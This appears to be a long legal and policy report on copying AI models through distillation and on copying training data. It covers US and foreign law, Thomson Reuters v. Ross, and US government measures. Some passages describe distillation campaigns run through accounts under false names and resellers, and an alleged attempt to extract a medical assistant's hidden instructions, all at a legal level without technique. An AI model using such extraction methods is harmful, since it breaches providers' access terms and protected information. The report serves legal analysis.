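The strongest evidence would normally come from the accused company's own files. Its training data, the programs that prepared the data and its payments to resellers could show which answers it collected and which model it trained on them. A statistical test on the finished model can help justify a demand for those records and reveal whether the company left anything out, but it can't show whether the company was entitled to use the answers.

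## The law on copying a model

American law has no rule written for distillation. A provider that sues a rival for copying its model has to rely on older areas of law, mainly contracts, trade secrets, copyright and unauthorised access to computers. Tiwari argues that none of these is enough on its own. Much depends on whether the rival bought the model's answers through an account in its own name, opened accounts under false names, or bought records of other people's conversations.

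Courts have given little guidance so far. Beck Reed Riden, a Boston law firm, knew of no published decision directly on the subject when it wrote *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, so most of the arguments below rest on cases about other kinds of copying.

### Terms of service

To win a breach of contract claim, a provider generally has to show that the rival accepted its terms and broke them, causing the provider a loss. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its outputs to develop "imitation frontier AI models", as Beck Reed Riden quotes them, though The Straits Times notes that the restriction has exceptions. Anthropic's commercial terms bar customers from using its models to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs. Claude* (2026). Google's terms for the Gemini API have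 prohibited customers from developing competing models.

Breach of contract is probably the provider's best claim against a rival that bought answers directly. The provider doesn't need to prove that the answers were secret or that it owns them. A customer who used a false name is normally still bound by the contract, though the provider has to find out who the customer was.

The loss is harder to prove. The rival paid for the answers, so the provider would have to show that it lost other business because of the copying. That requires evidence of how much the answers improved the rival's model, which outsiders rarely have.

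A company can cut off access more quickly than it can sue. In August 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude after learning that OpenAI's technical staff had been using its coding tools. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard in the industry, and Anthropic said it would still allow some access for benchmarking and safety tests. As of July 2026, International Business Times reported no lawsuit between the two companies.

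Testing a rival's model can look much like distilling it. In Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk testified that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said it was standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own. Beck Reed Riden expects accused companies to argue that they used the rival model's answers only for validation. The provider would then have to prove that the answers went into training.

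### Buyers who never accepted the terms

A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. If a reseller logs its customers' conversations with Claude and sells the logs to a laboratory that has no Anthropic account, the reseller may have broken Anthropic's terms, but Tiwari points out that the laboratory may have broken no contract. This gap matters in practice. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that Chinese companies were relying on third-party routers and networks of unauthorised resellers.

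The provider could instead accuse the laboratory of persuading the reseller to break its contract. The provider would have to show that the laboratory knew about the terms and intended the breach, or at least knew that its actions would cause one. An order for a million new conversations might be good evidence of this. Buying existing logs would be much weaker evidence, because the reseller had already broken the terms before the laboratory got involved.

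### When copyright law overrides a contract

A defendant can also argue pre-emption, meaning that the terms are unenforceable because they interfere with federal copyright law. Copyright law lets people use material that nobody owns. If a company could forbid such use through its terms, it might create something like a private copyright.

In X Corp. v. Bright Data, the social media company X sued a business that collected and sold public posts by X's users. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the case, partly because X was trying to control the copying of posts whose copyright belonged to its users. A distiller could make a similar argument about model outputs, which often have no copyright owner.

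Courts have since disagreed about how far pre-emption goes. In December 2025, a New York judge held that copyright law displaced a publisher's unjust enrichment claim against OpenAI for training on its articles (Sookman, 2025, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*). In March 2026, a California judge sent Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic back to a state court after agreeing that copyright law did not displace Reddit's claims. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, those claims included breach of contract and unjust enrichment.

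A model provider seems to have a stronger argument than X did. Its terms restrict customers who requested particular answers through an account, whereas X wanted to control posts that anyone could see. The terms also ban only one use of the answers, training a competing model, and let customers copy them for most other purposes. These differences may not persuade every court, but they make the Bright Data ruling a weaker precedent for distillers than it first appears.

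### What a provider can call secret

The main federal law on trade secrets is the Defend Trade Secrets Act. The owner must show that the information is valuable because it is not generally known or easy to discover by proper means, that the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, and that the defendant misappropriated it. A model's weights easily meet the first two conditions. But a distiller normally doesn't obtain the weights, and the provider sends the model's answers to anyone who pays.

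In *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, decided in January 2026, a woman claimed that OpenAI had taken "frameworks" she developed while using its public AI tool. According to Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, the judge dismissed her claim because she had voluntarily shared her ideas with a company that had no duty to keep them confidential. A provider that sends answers to millions of customers would face a similar objection if those customers had no duty to keep the answers confidential.

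Beck Reed Riden describes a more ambitious theory, in which the secret is everything the model has learned, which the owner spent heavily to develop and offers only through controlled access. This theory fits the economic complaint well, but a court would have to treat the model's behaviour as secret even though the provider sells outputs that show it. Hidden reasoning traces, which Anthropic encrypts, are a more promising candidate, because a copier who extracts them obtains specific information that the provider tried to withhold.

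### Reverse engineering and improper means

American trade secret law permits reverse engineering, which means studying a lawfully obtained product to learn how it works. A competitor can buy a blender, take it apart and build its own. A rival that queries a model through its own paid account can argue that it did the same. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive also permits people to observe, study and test a publicly available product, although according to its preamble a contract can restrict reverse engineering.

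The provider can reply that the rival used "improper means". The American statute's list of such means includes theft, bribery and misrepresentation, so thousands of accounts opened under false identities are better evidence than a large number of queries alone. Beck Reed Riden considers it an open question whether breaking the terms of service also makes the method improper.

The most useful precedent on the scale of copying is *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife ran a public website that gave life insurance quotes from its database. The defendants hired a hacker whose bot collected 43 million quotes in four days, and they used the data in a competing service. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that the whole database could be a trade secret even though anyone could look up a single quote, and that "using a bot to collect an otherwise infeasible amount of data" might be improper. In 2024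 the court upheld a finding that the defendants had used improper means to collect the data.

The scale is similar to that of the campaigns Anthropic reported. But the bot copied a large part of a database that Compulife already had. A language model writes most of its answers only when asked, so it is less obvious which existing secret the copier has taken. Compulife also gave the public only implied permission to look up quotes, whereas an AI provider may sell a customer the right to send millions of requests. Tiwari doubts that *Compulife* settles whether extraction within such express permission can ever be improper.

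These differences suggest that a trade secret claim is strongest against a copier who used false accounts to obtain hidden traces, and weak against one who bought ordinary answers openly. A claim against someone who bought logs is even harder to win, because the owner would have to show that the buyer knew, or had reason to know, that the seller had acquired a secret improperly.

xAI's unsuccessful suit against OpenAI shows how strictly a court can apply the requirement of misconduct by the defendant. xAI alleged that two former employees had taken source code and other confidential files to OpenAI. In February 2026 the judge dismissed the complaint because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI itself misappropriated anything, according to Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI*. She dismissed an amended complaint in June and did not allow another, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats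 X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). That case did not involve distillation, but a provider that traces queries to a reseller would similarly need evidence linking the reseller's conduct to the laboratory.

The same knowledge requirement protects many later users. A start-up might build a product on a public model without knowing that the model's developer had copied a competitor. Beck Reed Riden asks when such a company would have a duty to investigate. Public accusations against a model might put some companies on notice, but no clear rule exists.

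### OpenEvidence v. Pathway

OpenEvidence's lawsuit against Pathway Medical could have resolved some of these questions. In its February 2025 complaint, OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie had repeatedly tried to make its medical assistant reveal its standing instructions. It also accused Pathway of using stolen medical credentials to gain access, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025).

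A model's standing instructions are easier to describe as a trade secret than its general behaviour, because they are a specific text that the company wrote and did not intend customers to see. Gershenson and Pope (2026) point out in *Trade Secrets 2026* that courts usually protect a product's hidden workings more strongly than its visible features. But if a few questions reveal the instructions, a defendant can argue that they were easy to discover or that the owner had not taken reasonable measures to protect them.

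In June 2025 Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that OpenEvidence had not alleged access to any nonpublic information and that querying a public interface was lawful reverse engineering, according to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*. The alleged use of stolen credentials weakened this defence, since reverse engineering normally starts with lawful access.

The court never decided who was right. Doximity, which OpenEvidence was also suing, bought Pathway. In October 2025 OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case but kept its right to sue again, and it planned to pursue the allegations in its case against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle* (Manganis, 2026) reported that the three companies told the judge on 15 October 2026 that they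 had agreed in principle to settle. Five days later, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reported that OpenEvidence and Doximity had settled.

Even if OpenEvidence had won, the case would have been of limited help to a provider whose rival had trained a model on the provider's ordinary answers. A distiller can learn from answers that the provider meant to send, whereas Pathway allegedly sought a hidden document.

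### Who owns the answers and the weights

To win a copyright case, a plaintiff must prove that it owns a protected work and that the defendant copied original expression from it. Model outputs often don't qualify as protected works. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled that copyright requires a human author. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

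Stephen Thaler named a machine as the only author of a picture, so his case did not decide how much a human must contribute for a work to qualify for copyright. A novelist who heavily edits a model's draft may own the parts she wrote, but a model's solution to a copier's mathematics question is much less likely to qualify. Even if it did, the provider might not own it. In the Trinidad case, OpenAI's terms gave the user ownership of her outputs. A customer who owns an output is still bound by a promise about how to use it, so the provider's contract claim could survive even if its copyright claim fails.

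Sarah Tishler, a partner at Beck Reed Riden, says in the firm's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas* that a distiller tries to reproduce a system's behaviour, while copyright is better suited to copied text. For example, a surrogate may solve equations by the same method as its target without repeating any of the target's sentences.

Whether copyright protects a model's weights is unsettled. A developer can argue that the weights form part of a computer program, or that its engineers made creative choices when they selected the training data and designed the model. An opponent can argue that a training program, not a person, produced the numbers. The question matters more when someone steals the model's files than when someone distills the model. A distilled surrogate has its own weights, often in a different number and arrangement, so copyright in the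 target's weights would probably not help against it.

American law separately forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. OpenEvidence's lawsuit included a claim under this law. In the Ziff Davis case, the judge ruled that ignoring a robots.txt file, which lists the parts of a website that automated programs are asked to avoid, did not violate it. Anthropic's encryption looks more like a lock, but the law only protects access to copyrighted works, and reasoning written by a model may not be copyrighted. Standing instructions written by humans are more likely to be.

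### Computer access law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main American law against hacking. In a typical civil claim, the computer's owner must show that the defendant intentionally accessed it without permission or beyond the permission granted, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

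Two earlier decisions limit the use of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against distillers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had searched a database in exchange for money. The Supreme Court ruled that he had not violated the Act because he was allowed to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, an appeals court held that collecting publicly available data was not access "without authorization". Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) presents both decisions as narrow readings that confine the Act to intrusion.

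The case of a rival that buys access to a model and trains on its answers looks much like *Van Buren*, since the provider objects to the rival's purpose, not to the request itself. The *hiQ* decision is less directly relevant because an API usually requires an account. LinkedIn had difficulty with its computer access claim but did better under contract law, as the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

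Logging in with stolen credentials or returning under a new identity after a ban is a stronger basis for a claim. Ordinary accounts opened under false names are less certain, because the provider did grant access, though it might not have if it had known the truth. Someone who buys logs may never have accessed the provider's computers.

In August 2026, the appeals court in *Amazon v. Perplexity* lifted an order against Perplexity because it thought that users, not the company, had accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity's shopping assistant worked through the user's browser, and the company's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. A laboratory that forwards requests from its own servers could not rely on this reasoning so easily. As Cooley notes, the ruling was preliminary and left contract claims open.

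### Europe and China

European law also gives competitors some freedom to study software. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), the EU's highest court held that copyright does not protect a program's functions. World Programming had used licensed copies of SAS's statistical software to work out how it behaved, then written its own program to do the same tasks. EU law also invalidates some licence terms that stop a lawful user from observing and testing a program to learn its underlying ideas.

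That protection applies to someone who has the right to use a copy of the program. A customer of a hosted model never receives a copy, so a European court might not extend the rule to API queries. A distiller also uses the answers as training material, which goes beyond learning ideas from them. The SAS case therefore supports a competitor's freedom to reproduce a program's functions, but it does not establish that every method of doing so is lawful.

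A Beijing court reportedly used unfair competition law to protect the structure and parameters of an AI model. This approach could help an owner that cannot prove copyright, because the claim concerns a competitor's unfair use of the owner's investment. But the case seems to have involved copying the model itself, so it would not necessarily apply to a surrogate with different weights.

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, but said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, according to The Straits Times. They made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have asked the industry regulator what separates ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its outputs for training.

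An American court's judgment may be difficult to enforce against a company whose staff, records and assets are in China. Suing in China would avoid some of that difficulty, but the provider would have to prove its claim under Chinese law. Anthropic would also have to explain how its terms apply in a country where it does not sell Claude.

### The case against stronger rights

Giving providers exclusive rights over their models' behaviour would close several of these gaps, but it could also restrict ordinary competition. Anthropic's ban on building "a competing product or service" is broad because a general model can write software, answer medical questions and search legal documents. The ban binds customers, whereas an exclusive right would also bind companies that had never accepted the terms. Pathway called OpenEvidence's suit an attempt to thwart competition, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence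 Inc. v. Pathway Medical, Inc. et al*. Pathway had an interest in saying so, but a large company could use an uncertain claim to burden a small rival with legal costs.

Researchers need to query commercial models to compare them, test their safety and study how distillation works. Muennighoff and colleagues published their training questions and Gemini's reasoning traces, so other researchers could examine the results. If providers had a broad right over their models' outputs, they could block such work or approve only researchers they liked. Even a research exception might not cover a competitor's safety tests.

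Software companies also study each other's products to make them work together. A business that wants to switch models needs the new one to accept the same kinds of requests and return answers in a compatible format. The new model's developer may have to query the old model to learn that format. If a model's behaviour were private property, the old provider could use its ownership to keep customers from leaving.

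Providers reasonably reply that they spend heavily on their models, and that a competitor has less reason to invest in its own model if it can cheaply copy the skills of theirs. Weak legal protection may also encourage providers to hide more of their models' reasoning and monitor customers more closely, which harms researchers too. Tiwari therefore proposes a narrow federal rule based on the method and scale of extraction. A rule against false identities and stolen credentials would cover much of the conduct alleged in 2026 without restricting open research. A limit on scale alone is harder to justify, because honest customers also send millions of requests.

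| Claim | What the owner must prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The rival accepted the terms, broke them and caused a loss | Does not reach buyers of logs; loss is hard to measure |
| Inducing a breach | The buyer knew of the contract and caused someone to break it | The seller may have broken the terms before the buyer appeared |
| Trade secrets | A valuable secret, reasonable protection and misappropriation | Ordinary answers are not secret; reverse engineering is lawful |
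| Copyright | Ownership of a protected work and copying of its expression | Outputs may have no owner; a surrogate has different weights |
| Computer access (CFAA) | Access without or beyond permission, and at least $5,000 in losses | A paying customer has permission, even with an improper purpose |
| Unfair competition in China | Unfair use of the owner's investment | The reported case may not extend to training on answers |

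## The law on copying data through derived and synthetic material

A rival that trains only on rewritten or generated material may still infringe copyright, because making that material can involve copying the original. The medical publisher's competitor, for example, has to feed all 50,000 exam questions into a language model to rewrite them. Copyright protects the wording of the questions but not the medical facts in them. A court would therefore ask what the rival copied to make its training set, how much of the original expression the new questions contain, and whether the law excuses the copying.

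The closest precedent is Thomson Reuters v. Ross, although in that case people did the rewriting.

### From headnotes to training memos

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service. Its editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in judicial opinions. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that would answer plain-language questions with passages from about 10 million opinions. Thomson Reuters declined to license Westlaw content to Ross, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026).

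Ross then paid a contractor, LegalEase Solutions, to write about 25,000 training memos. The contractor turned headnotes into questions, paired them with passages from opinions and labelled each passage by how well it answered the question, as Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* describes. For example, a headnote might state that a landlord must give written notice before entering a tenant's home, and the memo would ask whether a landlord must give such notice. Ross's program learned from the labels which passages to show. Its customers saw the opinions, which anyone may copy, but never the headnotes.

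Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020. In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas left most of the dispute to a jury, but he later "studied the case materials more closely" and invited new motions, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025). Ross's own expert had conceded that the wording of the memo questions based on the headnotes resembled that of the headnotes and differed from that of the opinions. In February 2025 Bibas found that 2,243 of the 2,830 headnotes he considered were so clearly similar to the questions that no reasonable jury could disagree, according to Mondaq's *Copying Westlaw Headnotes To Train AI Legal Search Competitor*.

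On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld his ruling. It was the first federal appeals court to decide whether training an AI system on copyrighted material was fair use, the American doctrine that excuses some unauthorised copying.

Ross argued that the headnotes were not original enough for copyright. The court called the standard "extremely low" and held that the editors met it by choosing which points to include and how to express them. Ross also relied on the merger doctrine, which denies protection when an idea can be expressed in only one or a few ways. The court replied that different editors could summarise the same point differently. Protecting Westlaw's summaries therefore left everyone free to read the opinions and write their own.

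### The four fair use factors

American courts weigh four factors to decide whether copying is fair. National Law Review's *Westlaw Headnotes Meet AI Training* gives the court's findings on each:

| Factor | Whom it favoured | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | Thomson Reuters | Ross built a commercial product with the same purpose as Westlaw |
| Nature of the copied work | Ross | The headnotes were published and mostly factual |
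| Amount copied | Thomson Reuters | The memos copied whole headnotes |
| Effect on the market | Thomson Reuters | Ross competed with Westlaw and took material it could have licensed |

Under the first factor, Ross argued that it had copied the headnotes only as an intermediate step. Courts had accepted similar arguments about software, as in Sega v. Accolade (1992). Accolade, a game maker, copied Sega's code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console, and it had no other practical way to reach the parts of the code that copyright did not protect. But Ross could have written its questions from the opinions themselves. It used the headnotes because they made the work easier, and the court held that "[u]nlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

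The same court had been more sympathetic to UpCodes, a company that posts building standards online for free. In April 2026 the court upheld a preliminary ruling that UpCodes was likely to win on fair use. The law firm Reed Smith explains that UpCodes posted only standards that governments had adopted into law. Someone who wants to know what such a law requires needs its exact text, but a lawyer can learn the law from an opinion without reading Westlaw's summary.

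Ross also pointed out that it had used only a small fraction of Westlaw's millions of headnotes. The court treated each headnote as a separate work, so Ross's copying of whole headnotes still counted against it. The same approach could hurt a rival that copied even a small share of the medical publisher's questions, because each question is probably long and creative enough to have its own copyright.

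Using a contractor did not protect Ross, because the courts treated the contractor's copying as Ross's own. A developer that orders rewritten material from a data vendor therefore can't assume that only the vendor is liable. Judge Bibas also rejected Ross's defence of innocent infringement because the headnotes carried a copyright notice, according to Lerner David's *AI Training Held To Constitute Copyright Infringement* (2025).

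### Whether a lost licence fee counts as harm

Under the fourth factor, the court found harm to both the legal research market, where Ross hoped to replace Westlaw at comparable prices, and the market for licensing headnotes as AI training data. Thomson Reuters had not licensed its headnotes to others, but was using them to train its own search products. The court held that the lack of outside licences did not disprove that a licensing market existed, and called that market "rapidly developing".

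Counting lost licence fees as harm can make a fair use ruling circular, because an owner can charge for a use only if the law doesn't already allow it for free. A judge who relies on the unpaid fee to find the copying unfair has assumed that the fee was owed. At the Third Circuit hearing in June 2026, Ross made this objection to finding harm in a market for training data.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California had already refused to count such fees. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. He accepted that authors might one day sell training licences, but ruled that copyright law gave them no right to that market. In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria called the existence of such a market irrelevant because of the circularity problem.

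Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile the decisions. The California judges considered training a language model highly transformative, meaning that it gave the books a new purpose. The Third Circuit considered Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best". Judges might therefore ignore lost fees when the purpose is new and count them when it is not. The Third Circuit did not explicitly adopt this rule or address the circularity problem. Its finding that Ross competed directly with Westlaw would have counted against Ross even without the lost fees.

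If courts count lost licence fees, they will need evidence of what a training licence is worth. Baker Botts compares this question to patent disputes, where courts ask whether an earlier licence covered a similar use. A publisher's deal with an AI developer might bundle training rights with permission to display articles, so its price wouldn't show the value of the training rights alone. The price of a licence that settles a lawsuit may also reflect the parties' wish to avoid a trial.

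### The footnote on generative AI

Ross's program found existing passages and wrote nothing new. In footnote 7 of its opinion, the Third Circuit distinguished the program from the models in Bartz and in the pending copyright cases against OpenAI, because those models can generate original expression. The US Department of Justice had argued in the OpenAI litigation that training a language model is transformative. The court said that the government's concerns did not apply to Ross, without deciding whether they were valid.

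An AI medical tutor trained on rewritten exam questions would generate new explanations, like the models in Bartz and Kadrey, but it would also compete directly with the questions' publisher, as Ross did with Thomson Reuters. These decisions do not settle which fact matters more.

Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta on the evidence before him, but warned that "market dilution" could defeat fair use in a better-developed case. Under this theory, a flood of competing works from a model can harm the owner even if none resembles the originals. The publisher could also argue, then, that thousands of cheap generated questions had reduced its sales. It would still have to show that the rival copied its questions during training, since ordinary competition is not infringement.

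On 2 December 2026, the Third Circuit declined Ross's request for the full court to reconsider the case (Moreno, 2026, *3rd Circ. Won't Rehear Ross' Westlaw AI Copyright Appeal*). The remaining issues and damages go back to the trial court in Delaware. Ross no longer operates, so the precedent may be worth more to Thomson Reuters than any damages. The precedent binds federal trial courts only in the Third Circuit's region, which includes Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. In a separate case, Bartz, Anthropic has settled.

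### When the model itself may be a copy

In November 2025, two European courts reached different conclusions on whether the weights of a generator that memorises its training data contain a copy in the legal sense.

The German music-rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced recognisable lyrics in response to simple requests. The regional court held that the model had memorised the lyrics and that storing them in its weights was reproduction. EU law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, but the court held that this exception did not cover memorised lyrics. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, rather than the users who asked for the lyrics. The judgment was open to appeal.

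In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court rejected this argument because the model's weights did not store Getty's photographs. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

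The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the evidence was different. GEMA could show that the model output lyrics, while Getty did not claim that Stable Diffusion's weights stored its pictures. The medical publisher would have a stronger case if it could extract whole questions from a rival's generator, as researchers have extracted whole novels from commercial models. Under the Munich court's reasoning, the generator itself could then infringe, even if the rival removed every copied question from the synthetic dataset.

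### Facts, and the EU database right

American copyright does not protect facts, even if they were expensive to collect. In Feist v. Rural (1991), a publisher copied listings from a rural telephone company's directory, including four false entries that the company had planted to catch copiers. The entries proved the copying, but the Supreme Court still ruled for the publisher because an alphabetical list of names, towns and numbers was not original. Copyright can protect a creative selection or arrangement of facts, but not the facts themselves.

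The EU's 1996 Database Directive gives separate protection to collections of facts whose makers have invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. For 15 years, the maker can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part, which courts judge by quantity or quality. Repeatedly taking small parts can also infringe. The right is generally limited to makers based in the EU, so an American publisher usually can't rely on it.

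Rewording the contents does not necessarily avoid the database right. In a 2008 case, a publisher used a University of Freiburg list of important German poems to choose poems for a CD-ROM. The publisher considered each entry, left some out and took the poems' texts from its own sources. The EU's highest court held that this could still be extraction, because a database's contents can be transferred without technical copying.

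The same court has also limited the right. In British Horseracing Board v. William Hill (2004), it held that only money spent on collecting or checking existing data counts, not money spent on creating data. In CV-Online Latvia v. Melons (2021), it held that infringement requires a risk to the maker's ability to recover its investment. The exception for text and data mining also applies to the database right, so anyone with lawful access may copy a database for this purpose unless its owner has expressly reserved this use.

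### A paraphrased database

The medical publisher's best case is against a rival that rewrites all 50,000 questions. The program has to copy each question to process it, and under the reasoning in Ross this intermediate copying can infringe even if the tutor's users never see the originals. The rival also could have written new questions from the medical literature instead of copying the publisher's. A court that focused on the tutor's ability to generate new text might still find the copying fair.

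Whether the rewritten questions infringe copyright is a separate issue. Nobody owns the fact that trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole slows the breakdown of warfarin, so a new question about it with a different patient, symptoms and wording may be lawful to sell. If the rival changed only the patient's age and a few words, the new question would probably infringe.

The Third Circuit took this view of exam questions long before Ross. In Educational Testing Service v. Katzman (1986), the maker of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, accused a test-preparation company, the Princeton Review, of copying its questions. The Princeton Review argued that protecting the questions would give the SAT's maker control over the ideas they tested. The court disagreed because examiners can test the same idea with many different questions, and it upheld a preliminary order against the copying.

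Copying may be harder to prove when a modern program does the rewriting. Judge Bibas could compare Ross's memos with both the headnotes and the opinions, and see that the memos were closer to the headnotes. A program that first reduces each question to facts can remove those similarities, so the publisher might need the rival's files to prove its case.

The EU database right may not help much, even if the publisher is European. Much of the publisher's investment went into creating data rather than collecting it, because its staff wrote the questions. A company that collects and checks drug interactions from published studies would have a stronger claim, because the information existed before the company gathered it.

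### A statistical twin of a bank's records

A bank has a weak copyright claim against a rival that trains a generator on the bank's payment records. Each payment's date, amount and destination are facts. A complete record of payments involves no creative selection, and its columns are probably routine. Copying the records to train the generator would therefore probably not infringe American copyright, and neither would the artificial payments it produces. If the rival obtained the records improperly, the bank would have a better claim under trade secret or contract law.

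To claim the EU database right, the bank would first have to show a qualifying investment. Its payment records arise from its own business, so a court might treat them as created data, like the horse-racing board's lists. Money spent separately on checking the records might count. A fraud-prevention company that collects and verifies records from many banks would have a better argument.

If the right applies, loading the whole database into a generator would probably be extraction, whatever the generator later produced. The data-mining exception requires lawful access, so it would not help a rival that used leaked records. The finished twin is a harder case, because it may contain no substantial part of the original contents if it reproduces only general patterns, such as the share of fraud that occurs at night. But a twin that reproduces many real payments could contain a substantial part,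 even if it passed a similarity test. The bank's customers might also have rights of their own under data protection law if someone could identify them.

### Examples generated from a format

A rival that uses only the publisher's format has the strongest defence. Copyright doesn't protect the idea of a short patient history followed by a question, an answer and a doctor's explanation. In Baker v. Selden (1879), the US Supreme Court held that copyright in a book about a bookkeeping system did not give its owner control of the system or the blank forms needed to use it. The database right would not help the publisher either, since the rival has extracted none of the database's contents.

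Pasting the five free sample questions into a prompt carries a small risk. Under the approach in Ross, it copies five whole works, even though they are only 0.01 per cent of the collection. The harm would probably be slight, and the rival could avoid the risk by writing its own examples in the same format.

A larger uncertainty is that the general model may have trained on the publisher's questions and could reproduce one for a rival that had never seen it. Direct infringement in American law doesn't require intent. Someone who independently writes a similar question isn't liable, but a court might not treat a question as independent if the model that wrote it had memorised the original.

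## Government measures against unauthorised distillation

A provider may have little hope of collecting damages from a company whose staff and assets are in China. The American government can put pressure on such a company by, for example, restricting its supply of American technology or freezing its assets. As of early December 2026, it had apparently done neither in response to distillation. It had issued a memorandum and the September advisory, and several bills were pending in Congress.

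| Measure | Status | Whom it targets | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum NSTM-4 | In force since 23 April 2026 | No named company | Agencies help American developers and look for ways to punish copiers |
| Entity List | In force, as part of export controls | Foreign companies that the government considers a threat to its security or foreign policy | Exporters need a licence, which the government often refuses |
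| H.R. 8283 | A House committee approved it on 22 April 2026 | Foreign companies that distil closed American models, and foreign suppliers of accounts | Public list, vote on the Entity List, possible asset freeze |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Sponsors introduced it on 22 October 2026 | No named company | Voluntary standards |
| CHINA FIREWALL Act | Sponsors introduced it on 1 October 2026 | Chinese open-weight models | Ban on government devices and in software that agencies buy |

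### The White House memorandum

Michael Kratsios's office sent NSTM-4 to the heads of government departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum on adversarial distillation*. The memorandum describes industrial-scale distillation campaigns by foreign organisations, mainly in China, but Defense One (2026) noted that it names no company. Kratsios wrote that the administration would help American developers identify such campaigns, build defences and find ways to punish offenders, according to AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). A memorandum to officials can't create a new offence, so any punishment must rely on existing government powers.

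A day later, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a think-tank policy paper, criticises the memorandum for not specifying which powers the government would use. It also calls for policy on the advanced chips that companies need to train new models on collected answers, including chips rented abroad. Later, on 16 November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

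### The Entity List and the case of Zhipu

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign companies that Americans may not freely supply. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decide which companies to add, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) explains. They need specific facts that give them reason to believe a company threatens American security or foreign policy interests, but not a court ruling. This standard is probably broad enough to cover distillation without a new law.

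No company appears to be on the list for distillation. Zhipu has been on it since January 2025, but for AI research that the department said helped to modernise China's military. The department added no companies between October 2025 and 23 November 2026, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. The seven it added on 23 November include a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, which called the decision a mistake. The stated reason for adding the seven was the risk that advanced chips would reach unauthorised users, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

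A government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the US blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, Stan (2026) reported in June in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. Even if DeepSeek had been listed, the reason would not necessarily have been distillation.

Zhipu's case suggests that a listing would not stop a company from collecting a model's answers. Zhipu was already on the list when it allegedly collected answers from Claude in 2026, and resellers who use false identities ignore both export rules and the terms of service.

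Putting a company on the Entity List could do more to limit how it uses the answers, because training on them takes chips. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 75,000 advanced chips to Alibaba by 11 May 2026, before the public accusations against the company, but none had shipped. Adding Alibaba itself to the list would make such approvals unlikely.

### Freezing a company's assets

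The president can declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and then block a company's property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Americans may not do business with a blocked company, and any money it has in an American bank is frozen. Blocking is a harsher penalty than placement on the Entity List, which mainly restricts what a company can receive.

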